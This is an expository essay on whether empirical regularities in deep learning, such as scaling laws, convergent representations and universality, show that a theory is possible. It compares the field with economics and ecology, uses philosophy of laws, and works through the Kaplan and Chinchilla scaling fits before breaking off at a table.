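# Do regularities in deep learning show that a theory of it is possible? A comparison with economics and ecology

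## What the regularities are and what would count as a law

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs, called neural networks, that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers depend on it. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and no general theory explains why they work as well as they do. Yet the results show regularities. A network's error falls along a smooth curve as the network grows, separately trained networks come to represent their inputs in similar ways, and some internal parts recur across many networks. Some researchers see these patterns as the first laws of a future theory. Others answer that ecology and economics have long had smooth curves and recurring patterns, but neither has developed a unified predictive theory.

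### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into another, such as the probabilities that the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a lorry. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting every negative number to zero. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large modern network has hundreds of billions of them.

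Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. The programmer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. The computer then works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and each parameter takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

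θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the full list of parameters after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. For example, if there is only one parameter and the loss is (θ − 3)², the slope at a starting point of θ = 0 is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3, where the loss is zero. Real training does this with billions of parameters at once, usually estimating the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step.

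An experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and loss value during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies the obstacle to a theory as complexity rather than hidden information. We know the update rule exactly, but not what it will produce when billions of parameters interact over messy data. Most of the regular behaviour the paper describes is in macroscopic statistics, which average over many parts. The most important of these is the test loss, the loss on examples the network did not see in training. The paper also concedes that most macroscopic statistics follow no simple law, or at least none that anyone has found.

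As an input passes through a neural network, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. One can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in this space or to a single unit of the network. For example, a feature might be an edge at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation.

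### Three regularities

Scaling laws are empirical formulas for a network's loss. A team trains networks of one design at several sizes and on several amounts of data, fits a curve to the test losses, and uses the curve to estimate the loss of a network larger than any it has trained. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form as L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, counted in words or pieces of words. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Computation enters through N and D, since a bigger network and more data both require more of it.

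The terms A/N^α and B/D^β are power laws, which are relations of the form y = c·x^k, where the exponent k sets how fast y changes with x. If c = 8 and k = −0.5, then y is 8, 4, 2 and 1 when x is 1, 4, 16 and 64, so multiplying x by four halves y from any starting point. If k were −0.1, halving y would take 1,024 times as much x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c + k·log x, so the points lie on a straight line of slope k when both axes are logarithmic. The full formula for the loss is not quite a power law, because the constant E bends this line as the loss nears its floor.

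Two networks have convergent representations if they arrange the same inputs in a similar geometry. Researchers compare these arrangements because networks with different designs or random starting points need not have any internal numbers in common, and a unit in one has no natural counterpart in the other. They check, for example, whether photographs that lie close together in one network's representation also lie close together in the other's. The claim is that they tend to, and more so as networks improve. The strongest version is that even networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are approaching one common representation.

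Researchers who study the internal parts of trained networks report that some features and circuits keep appearing in networks that nobody designed to contain them. Edge detectors in image-processing networks are one reported example. The more general claim, called universality, is that different networks, trained separately, end up with the same representations, features or circuits.

### Regularity, law and theory

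A regularity is a pattern that recurs across many cases, whether or not anyone can explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists the tides among the regularities that scientists thought were important but, unlike laws, needed explanation. A theory is a small set of general principles from which one can derive and predict many regularities and their limits.

Gases provide examples of a regularity, a law and a theory. The regularity is a pattern in a table of measurements: a gas's pressure doubles when its volume is halved at constant temperature. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T (R is a constant), and it holds over a wide range when an experimenter deliberately changes these quantities. The theory is statistical mechanics, which treats the gas as an enormous number of moving particles.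 Physicists can use it to derive the gas law and to explain why the law fails when the gas is so dense that attractions between molecules matter.

Simon and colleagues are encouraged by this sort of history. They cite Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, who found empirical laws that others later explained by deeper principles, and they expect the same to happen in deep learning, under a theory of training that they call learning mechanics. But their examples include only regularities that a theory did eventually explain.

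A law, which lies between a regularity and a theory, is harder to define. Philosophers long took a law to be a true statement without exceptions, and took their models from physics. By that standard biology and economics have hardly any laws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) makes clear, and deep learning would presumably have none. The standard is too strict even for physics. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, points out that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism break down where quantum effects matter, and that physicists expect general relativity to break down at extremely short distances. Physicists still use both theories to explain things, and they used Maxwell's equations this way long before anyone knew where the equations would fail.

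### Invariance comes in degrees

Woodward replaces the requirement that a law have no exceptions with invariance, the degree to which a relation keeps holding when conditions change. The most important changes are interventions. An intervention on a quantity X changes X in such a way that, if another quantity Y also changes, it does so only because of X. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm reliably enough to be used for forecasting. But if someone fixed the needle at randomly chosen readings, the storms would not change, because air pressure causes both the needle's movement and the weather. The relation between needle and storm holds through many changes in background conditions, but it doesn't give anyone a way to cause or prevent a storm.

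A relation must therefore hold under at least some interventions on its own variables, but relations that meet this condition differ in how wide a range of changes they hold under. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 imagined a driver measuring how a car's speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. On a flat, dry road the relation may be very exact, but a hill, a headwind or a dirty spark plug will upset it. The laws of thermodynamics hold through all of these changes, and any change that upset them would also upset the pedal relation, so they hold over a wider range. Similarly, the van der Waals equation holds more widely than the ideal gas law because it allows for the size of the molecules and their mutual attraction, and so also applies to denser gases.

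Two relations often hold under different ranges of changes, with neither range including the other. Woodward answers that researchers in each science care about certain changes. Physicists want their basic laws to hold wherever and whenever an experiment is done. Microeconomists want their relations to hold when prices change or people learn something new, but don't need them to hold under brain surgery that might make a selfish shopper generous. Woodward also separates invariance from scope, the number of different systems that a relation covers. A formula for one type of spring has very little scope, but it may hold for that spring under many different stretches. A relation can also have wide scope but little invariance, which is the more likely problem in deep learning. A pattern may appear in a thousand networks simply because people trained them all in much the same way.

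Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, rejects the sliding scale and argues that laws differ from accidents in kind. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. They would still have been copper if copper had been an insulator. In that case the accident holds but the law that copper conducts electricity does not, so the conditions under which an accident holds do not always fall within those under which a law holds. The example works, but only by supposing a law of nature false, which no experimenter can arrange. Lange's later account of sciences like ecology also ties their laws to a limited range, set by the purposes of the science. Whether or not laws differ from accidents in kind, then, anyone who calls a relation in such a field a law has to state its range.

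Whether to use the word "law" is partly a matter of taste. Woodward at first reserved it for relations like Maxwell's equations, with broad scope and a large, clearly described range. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, allows that one may simply stipulate that every invariant relation is a law, and Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, defines laws as generalizations that remain invariant under various sorts of changes. On this broader usage, a law is a regularity that also holds under a stated range of interventions and new conditions. It is then more useful to ask how invariant deep learning's relations are, and over what range, than to ask whether it has laws. Calling a relation a "scaling law" does not answer that question.

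Han and colleagues put that question to the scaling formula by altering the training data in controlled ways. Some alterations lose no information, because one can always recover the original, as with a reversible recoding of the words. In tests on text, images and speech, alterations of this kind left the exponents and the floor almost unchanged. Others destroy information, for example by merging several words into one. The curves then levelled off early, and Han and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases:

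L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

The new quantity ρ is the fraction of information about the thing to be predicted that remains after the alteration; ν, κ and μ are further constants. When ρ is 1, the formula reduces to the original. As ρ falls, the network needs more data to do equally well, and the floor rises. This extension is rather like the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, but it rests on much less evidence, since each fit used only four to six network sizes and five or six amounts of data.

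Their proof concerns the best possible predictor, whereas training has to find a good predictor by small steps. Encrypting the inputs with a strong cipher and a fixed key also loses no information, but a network would learn almost nothing from the encrypted inputs. So the exponents cannot be invariant under every lossless change, and experiments are needed to find out which changes preserve them.

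Scaling laws at least have the right form for such a test, since an experimenter sets N and D and measures L. The claims about representations and features need rewording first. "Separately trained networks have similar representations" does not relate a change in one quantity to a change in another, so there is nothing to intervene on. A testable version would state how the similarity depends on the networks' data, design and size, and an experimenter could then vary each of these.

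### Why ecology and economics

Organisms eat, shelter and crowd out one another, and people and firms trade and compete. The parameters of a neural network also interact, since the right adjustment to any one of them during training depends on the values of the others. In all three cases, the individual parts are hard to follow, but totals and averages can behave quite regularly. The number of species S in a given group on an island grows with the island's area A roughly as the power law S = c·A^z, where the constants c and z vary between groups of species and sets of islands. In a perfectly competitive market, greater demand for a product raises its price if supply stays the same. Yet neither ecology nor economics has a unified theory that can be used to derive its patterns and predict where they will fail.

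Regularities in all three fields can be compared by their invariance, meaning how well they hold when background conditions change. The ecologist John Lawton held that communities of species are too subject to historical accident for useful general laws. *Against Lawton's contingency thesis* (Linquist 2015) restates this in Woodward's terms as the claim that causal relations in such communities are unstable when background conditions change. One can also ask whether relations involving prices or test loss are unstable in this way. Including ecology and economics also corrects for a bias in the choice of examples. Simon and colleagues take most of their parallels from physics, where theories eventually explained many of the regularities. Judging how strongly regularities indicate a coming theory requires looking at fields where they were found but no theory followed.

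These regularities raise two questions. The first is whether they set deep learning apart from ecology and economics, or are the kind of pattern that large interacting systems produce anyway. The second is how far they support the hope that deep learning has lawlike tractability, meaning that a theory with a few general, quantitative and predictive principles can capture its behaviour. Even if its regularities are no more invariant than those of ecology, deep learning might still get such a theory, because experiments on networks are much easier to run than experiments on forests.

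## Three views of what the regularities show

Researchers who agree that these regularities exist draw different conclusions from them. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of training is emerging. Others compare neural networks to the weather or a living body, whose overall behaviour can be regular even though nobody can explain it part by part. A third group thinks the regularities come mostly from the data, so a theory of networks alone would miss their source.

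### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence for their forecast. In a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Simon recalled that the five began as advice for young researchers, and that the group only later decided they were evidence of a coming theory. Daniel Kunin, the other lead author, said that the group had picked the approaches it found most promising. So the list is a collection of successes, and we can't tell from it how many other attempts failed.

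Mathematicians can already solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, for example, the programmer leaves out the nonlinear step between layers. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently. Take the smallest case, with two layers of one weight each. For an input x the output is w₁w₂x, and suppose that the right answer is always s·x. Write a for the product w₁w₂, which training should bring to s. If the two weights start out equal, the inputs have a standard size and each training step is very small, then a changes over time t at these rates:

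two layers: da/dt = 2a(s − a)

one layer: da/dt = s − a

If a starts at 0.001, the two-layer network gets halfway to its target after about 1.0 units of time when s is 4 and about 3.5 units when s is 1. The one-layer network takes about 0.7 units in both cases. The two-layer network therefore learns a strong pattern in the data well before a weak one, while the one-layer network learns both at the same pace. Simon and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Andrew Saxe and others, who found the same order of learning in larger deep linear networks under certain starting conditions. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the simplified case may capture part of how they learn.

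Theorists can also solve networks whose output changes in direct proportion to any change in the parameters. They can predict the test loss of these networks accurately, but the networks' internal representations never change, and such networks often need more data than real ones do. Nobody has yet found a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both the data and the parameters.

The next line of evidence comes from theories of infinitely wide networks, where width is the number of units in each layer. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it works for a real parcel of air because the parcel contains so many. The result for networks depends on how quickly theorists shrink the last layer's weights as the width grows. Training hardly changes the internal representations if these weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width. If they shrink in proportion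 to 1/width, the other weights have to move further to produce the same output, and the network learns features.

Finite networks show the same split. Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration in which a network with 200 units was trained to imitate one with only three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell. Many theorists take such results as a sign that a practical network is a rough approximation to an ideal infinite one, much as a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They admit that nobody has proved it or even made it precise, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that one couldn't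 get in any other way.

The third item on their list is simple empirical laws about macroscopic statistics. Scaling laws are the most important of these. Another concerns networks that sort pictures into classes. Late in training, the last internal layer of such a network represents all the cats by nearly the same point and all the dogs by another, and the points for the different classes end up equally far apart. The steepness of the loss also tends to rise during training and then level off at a value that depends on the learning rate.

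Another of these laws has already followed the route that Simon and colleagues expect. In the two-layer example above, w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training if the steps are very small. Researchers first noticed the general version of this as a curiosity of linear networks. They later explained it by a symmetry, since doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change what the network computes. The same reasoning let them find conserved quantities in ordinary nonlinear networks and predict how the noisier steps of real training would break their conservation.

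Work on scaling laws hasn't got nearly as far. No existing framework reliably predicts their exponents in realistic settings from the data and the network's design, though some recent work has begun to. Simon and colleagues call such a prediction a decisive test of any theory of scaling. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic 2026 essay by a researcher in the field, explains that the test would be demanding because a single number, the exponent, has to reflect everything relevant about the data, the network's design and the training method.

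The fourth line of evidence is about hyperparameters, the settings that a programmer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the width. Programmers usually find good values by trial and error, which is expensive for a large network. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the width grows, so a value that works for a small network may be wrong for a large one. Theorists studying infinite width worked out how to change the learning rate and the starting weights with width so that the network keeps learning features. With these changes, the best value of the remaining adjustable number stays nearly constant as the width grows, so programmers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. In the Imbue interview, Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if one knows how materials behave at different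 sizes.

This is a good example of invariance, because programmers change the width on purpose and the relation still holds. The mathematics behind it describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths programmers use.

### The argument from shared behaviour

The last line of evidence is that very different networks often behave alike. Simon and colleagues call such behaviour "universal", and they apply the word to more than similar representations, features or circuits. They note that two rival designs for image-processing networks perform about equally well when researchers match their size, data and training methods. Image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. Different kinds of data also have statistics in common. Word frequencies in many languages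 follow a power law, and so do certain statistics of photographs and sounds.

They argue from these facts that a theory is possible. If many networks behave alike despite their differences, the behaviour must depend mainly on what the networks share. A description of what they share can leave out the details of each one, so it should be simpler than a full description of any particular network. Kunin told Imbue that without such shared behaviour, every model would need its own theory. *thoughts on learning mechanics* compares the networks to apples, which fall at about the same rate in New York and Paris because the same law governs both.

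The argument gives a reason to look for a common explanation, but it has some weak points. One is that it needs a definite class of systems. Preetum Nakkiran, a machine learning researcher, raised this difficulty in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of opinion. If a "deep network" can have any design, it can imitate any computer, and a theory of deep learning becomes a theory of all learning by computers. If the term covers only the designs now in use, the theory may fail for the next one. Nobody has defined the reasonable designs in between, or the "natural" data on which deep learning works.

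A description can also be simpler than a large network and still be extremely complicated. Most language models, for example, share the fact that they learned from much of the text on the internet, which is itself extremely complicated. A shared cause also does not always lead to a quantitative theory. Simon and colleagues themselves mention convergent evolution, in which different species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Biologists can explain this resemblance, but they can't use the explanation to calculate what the next fast swimmer will look like, as physicists can calculate the fall of an apple.

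### Replies to sceptics

Simon and colleagues want a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour, and they expect its predictions to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise unusual networks. They think researchers can settle ten open problems, including the prediction of scaling exponents, within the next decade.

The most obvious objection is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, and that some regularities became visible only once they were built. The field has also attracted many more researchers, from physics, neuroscience and elsewhere, and the major sciences generally took at least several decades to develop. Simon added in the interview that earlier theorists were asking a different question. They wanted general guarantees that a simple model would perform well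 on new examples, and paid little attention to the details of training or the structure of real data.

Nakkiran answered in the 2023 survey that the failure is less complete than people think. If nobody understood anything about deep learning, engineers couldn't predict what adding one more parameter to a network would do, but they have good intuitions about the effects of most changes. He also pointed out that Boyle's law, though inexact, was a stepping stone to thermodynamics. These replies are good reasons not to read too much into past failure, but they don't add evidence that a theory exists. For that, one has to go back to the five lines.

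A second objection is that theorists understand only very primitive networks, far from a modern language model. In the same survey Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, said that theory had not yet caught up even with the deep learning of 2014. Meanwhile engineers had moved on to combining data from many sources with several training objectives, which makes a theory harder still. Simon and colleagues agree that theory will take a long time to reach language models. In the meantime they expect "local theories" of particular parts of the process, like the rule for transferring learning rates between networks of different widths. Such theories are useful, but a collection of them isn't yet a unified theory. Simon hopes that they will broaden and eventually join up.

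Other sceptics say that a theory of training is too far removed from what matters, which is a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities, personality and goals. Simon and colleagues answer that scientists can study deep learning at several levels. They compare their own work to physics, the search for features and circuits to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They accept that mathematics about training will not on its own explain what a network's internal parts mean. This limits the forecast considerably, because someone who wants to know why a chatbot gives a particular answer would still need to study its features, circuits and behaviour.

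Finally, some people think that AI will understand itself before humans do, so there's no point in humans trying. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that the breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that humans need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI systems. Whoever makes the discoveries, people who raise this objection assume that there is a theory to discover.

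*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a reviewer outside the field, found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. A few days later, the same reviewer wrote in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks were more interesting than expected.

### Neural networks as complex systems

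Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a different comparison in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding the units and circuits responsible for what it does. They think this approach treats a network like clockwork, which has a few parts with definite jobs and can be followed step by step, when a network is really a complex system. Such a system has an enormous number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and properties that a few of the same parts would not have. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule of air, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up what individual nerve cells do.

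Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can hold in mind has to fit in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same things, and nobody would have needed the large one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

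Keeping only the main patterns shortens a description but leaves out unusual cases. A short rule for recognising pedestrians might cover people walking upright in daylight and miss someone crouching behind a pram. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's size goes into handling cases like this, where no simple rule works. A model is also most likely to do something dangerous in these cases, so an explanation that leaves them out is of little use for safety.

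They support the argument with two results from interpretability research that were not invariant under fairly small changes. In 2021 researchers found what seemed to be a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the unit responded to something else. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of units that appeared to carry out one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the team changed the format of the task slightly, these units accounted for the model's performance less well.

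Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend trying to understand networks from the top down. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances", which for them means studying patterns of activity across many units. Researchers can often remove whole layers of a model without changing its overall behaviour much, which suggests that the individual parts matter less than how they work together. Their preferred method is representation engineering, which Hendrycks has used himself. Researchers using it find patterns of activity that correspond to, say, honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.

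The complex-systems view is compatible with many of the regularities that encourage Simon and colleagues. A scaling law is about as high-level as a description of a network can be, and it fits on one line. It can't predict how a model will answer a particular question, but the ideal gas law works even though it can't predict where a particular molecule will be. The compression argument rules out a short explanation of every answer a model gives, but it doesn't rule out a short theory of averages, because such a theory doesn't have to explain the unusual cases.

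Simon and colleagues accept most of this. They say that tracking the individual parameters of a practical network is nearly hopeless, and they compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. But they expect to derive the aggregate laws from the rule by which each parameter changes, and they hope this will eventually give the search for features and circuits a firmer basis. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, expect that inspecting the lower levels will often be unnecessary and sometimes misleading. They also care more about the unusual cases, which even a completely successful theory of averages would leave unexplained.

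### Regularities of the data

The compression argument leaves open where a terabyte of complexity comes from. The design of a modern network fits in a fairly short program, and the parameters start at random values that contain no information about the world. Nearly all the information about the world in a trained network must therefore come from its training data. Simon described to Imbue the idea that the complexity is in the data and the model can be "kind of dumb".

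Some researchers go further and treat the regularities as facts about data that almost any good learning method would reveal. They argue that because deep learning works reasonably well with many designs and training methods, the explanation must be some property of real-world data that makes it possible to learn from, rather than any one design or method.

Applied to scaling laws, the argument is roughly that a large body of text contains a few patterns that matter a great deal, such as common words and basic grammar, many more that matter less, and an enormous number that hardly matter, such as facts about a single village. A network tends to learn the patterns that reduce its loss the most first, much like the two-layer network above. With more parameters or more text it learns more of them, but each new pattern reduces the loss by less than the last. If these reductions fall off as a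 power law, the loss will follow a power law as well. People who hold this view generally allow that the design of the network affects the constants in the formula, and that a network with a poor enough design won't follow the curve at all. But they expect any sufficiently flexible design to give a curve of the same general shape, and artificial data with a different structure to give a different curve.

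A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* reached a similar conclusion from the state of the theory. The commenter argued that by 2026 theorists had developed sophisticated mathematics about networks and training but still had great difficulty connecting it to the most advanced language models. If the mathematics had been worse, nobody could have told whether the missing complexity was in the learning process or in the data. Because it was good and still fell short, the complexity was more likely to be in the data. The commenter compared this to research on nerve cells, which doesn't explain the brain but helps show how much of the brain's complexity lies inside the cells and how much in how they are organised.

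The reviewer was not convinced, because theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated mathematics that didn't connect with practice, and it is unclear why the same failure ten years later should tell us much more. The commenter had also cited a family of theorems showing that no learning method works well on every possible kind of data, and concluded that any success must depend on structure in the data. The reviewer replied that it must equally depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing however much data it is given. The reviewer added that even if theories of training had failed completely, that wouldn't show that a theory of data exists or would be any more useful.

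A 2016 experiment shows at least that a theory of deep learning can't leave out the data. Researchers gave networks training examples with randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned them anyway, although nothing in the labels could help with new examples. So the same kind of network, trained in the same way, can either learn something general or merely memorise, depending on the data. A theory based only on the network and its training method could not distinguish these cases.

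Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it, and they include both in learning mechanics. They point out that scaling exponents may depend on the design of the network and the training method as well as on the data. They also concede that if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of data, then researchers who study networks may really be studying data. Kunin told Imbue that theorists had often left the data until last because they preferred problems that suited their favourite mathematical tools.

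Their reply is probably right, since the rock and the random labels both count against only one kind of theory. But it makes the forecast more demanding, because the theory of data hardly exists yet. *thoughts on learning mechanics* is favourable to the programme, but says its writer has not come across a satisfying theory of data. The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* gave an example. Writing a program in Ruby is obviously more like writing one in Python than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how to work out that similarity in a principled way from only a loss function for each task.

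Lipton suggests, in the 2023 survey by Goldblum and colleagues, that the gap is an old one. Before deep learning, experts chose by hand which properties, or features, of an image or text a program should consider. Theorists felt they understood the simple programs that learned from these features. But practitioners said that one good feature mattered more than any difference between learning methods, and nobody had a theory of what made a feature good. Deep networks now find their own features, so this unsolved problem has become part of what theorists are trying to explain.

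The problem is harder the more of the data's structure matters. Text comes from people, and photographs show landscapes, animals and streets. If a theory had to describe everything in them that a network can learn, it would have to cover much of what linguists, economists and ecologists study, and those fields have no unified theory. Simon and colleagues hope the problem is much easier because, they say, networks in many cases seem to learn from a small set of statistics of the data, which researchers could measure and put into the theory. Physicists similarly measure a material's density instead of deriving it.

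### Where the views part

The three views imply different predictions about which changes would alter the regularities. If the regularities belong mainly to the data, then changing the data should alter the scaling exponents, and changing the design of a reasonably good network should alter them much less. If the training process matters just as much as the data, then new designs and training methods should also alter the exponents, in ways that a theory of training could predict. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument suggests that high-level patterns will survive many changes that invalidate explanations based on single units and circuits. Researchers can test each prediction by varying one factor at a time.

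They also disagree about which sciences to compare deep learning with. Simon and colleagues look mainly to physics, while Hendrycks and Hiscott look to meteorology, biology and psychology. Simon and colleagues do use biology and psychology to describe the other levels at which a network can be studied, which led someone in the discussion of their paper to ask whether there will be a theory of biology or a formal theory of psychology. The question matters because those fields also have regularities.

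The hardest disagreement is over whether regularities in aggregate quantities reveal anything about the mechanisms beneath them. Simon's example in the Imbue interview was the gas laws, which helped scientists guess that gases consist of moving molecules. But near certain critical temperatures, magnets and fluids follow the same laws although they consist of different things, because the small details cancel out at large scales. The more widely a regularity holds, the less it may reveal about any one of the systems that show it. The smooth fall of the loss could be an example. Some researchers suspect that a network learns in many small, sudden jumps, each adding one particular ability, and that the curve looks smooth only because it sums so many of them.

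## How well the scaling laws for loss hold, and what explains them

Scaling laws are fairly easy to test, because researchers can fit a formula to small networks and check whether it predicts the loss of the next large one.

### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When only one resource was in short supply, the loss followed a pure power law in that resource:

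L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. C is the amount of computation, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, assuming the programmer divides it optimally between model size and training. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The relations held over six orders of magnitude in N and eight in C, but only a little over two in D.

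Some changes in conditions made little difference. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on kinds of text that the networks had not trained on. It was higher than the loss on the kind they had trained on by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together.

A pure power law falls towards zero, and no language model's loss can do that, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues knew the curves would have to flatten but saw no sign of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor:

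L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The floor E stands for the loss of an ideal predictor. The other terms are the loss added by using a finite network and by training it on a finite amount of text.

The exponents in the 2022 formula look very different from those of 2020, but they describe only the part of the loss above the floor. If data are unlimited, the formula gives a loss of 2.46 for 100 million parameters and 2.04 for a billion. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.08 would give the same proportional drop, and Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 with networks of about this size. But from 100 billion to a trillion parameters, the 2022 formula falls only from 1.76 to 1.72, as if the exponent were 0.01. So a curve with a floor can look like a straight line on a log-log plot over the tested range and flatten at larger sizes.

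The bend appears in real networks. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) includes a test on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50, a very large error on this scale.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the terms of the formula are:

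A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Loss is measured in nats. A loss of L nats means the model gives the correct next token a probability of e^−L on (geometric) average, which here is about 14%. Ten times as many parameters would multiply the 0.083 by 10^−0.34, or 0.46. The loss would fall by 0.045 to 1.89, most of which is the floor, and the average probability would rise to 15%.

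Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of compute. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, so Chinchilla, the smaller model, should be better. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model close to Gopher. Given ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann's group attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which programmers usually lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all runs and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was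 still high. This made short training runs look worse than they needed to be, so extra parameters looked like a better use of computation than extra data.

Another cause was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves came out cleaner without them. In small networks these tables hold a large share of the parameters. When the curves fitted in 2022 are restricted to the network sizes used in 2020 and the tables are left out, the best size grows roughly as C^0.78, close to the C^0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. Counting all the parameters gives C^0.51. Leaving out the tables therefore gave cleaner curves but an exponent that was misleading for large models, and several laboratories built models that were too big for their training data.

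### Refitting the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the 2022 fit. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered about 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required some 600,000 training runs instead of a few hundred.

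A member of the original team confirmed the main cause, which was that the program searching for the best constants averaged the errors instead of summing them. This made the errors look so small that the program stopped early. The team had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. With both problems corrected, the formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's. The published constants imply about 70, so Hoffmann and colleagues had in effect relied on their two other methods instead of the formula, and those methods gave the right answer.

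*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit, which uses 217 of the lower-compute runs and measures the errors differently. The table below compares the constants and shows what each fit implies for a model like Chinchilla.

| Fit | E | α | β | Loss | Gain from 10× parameters | Gain from 10× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
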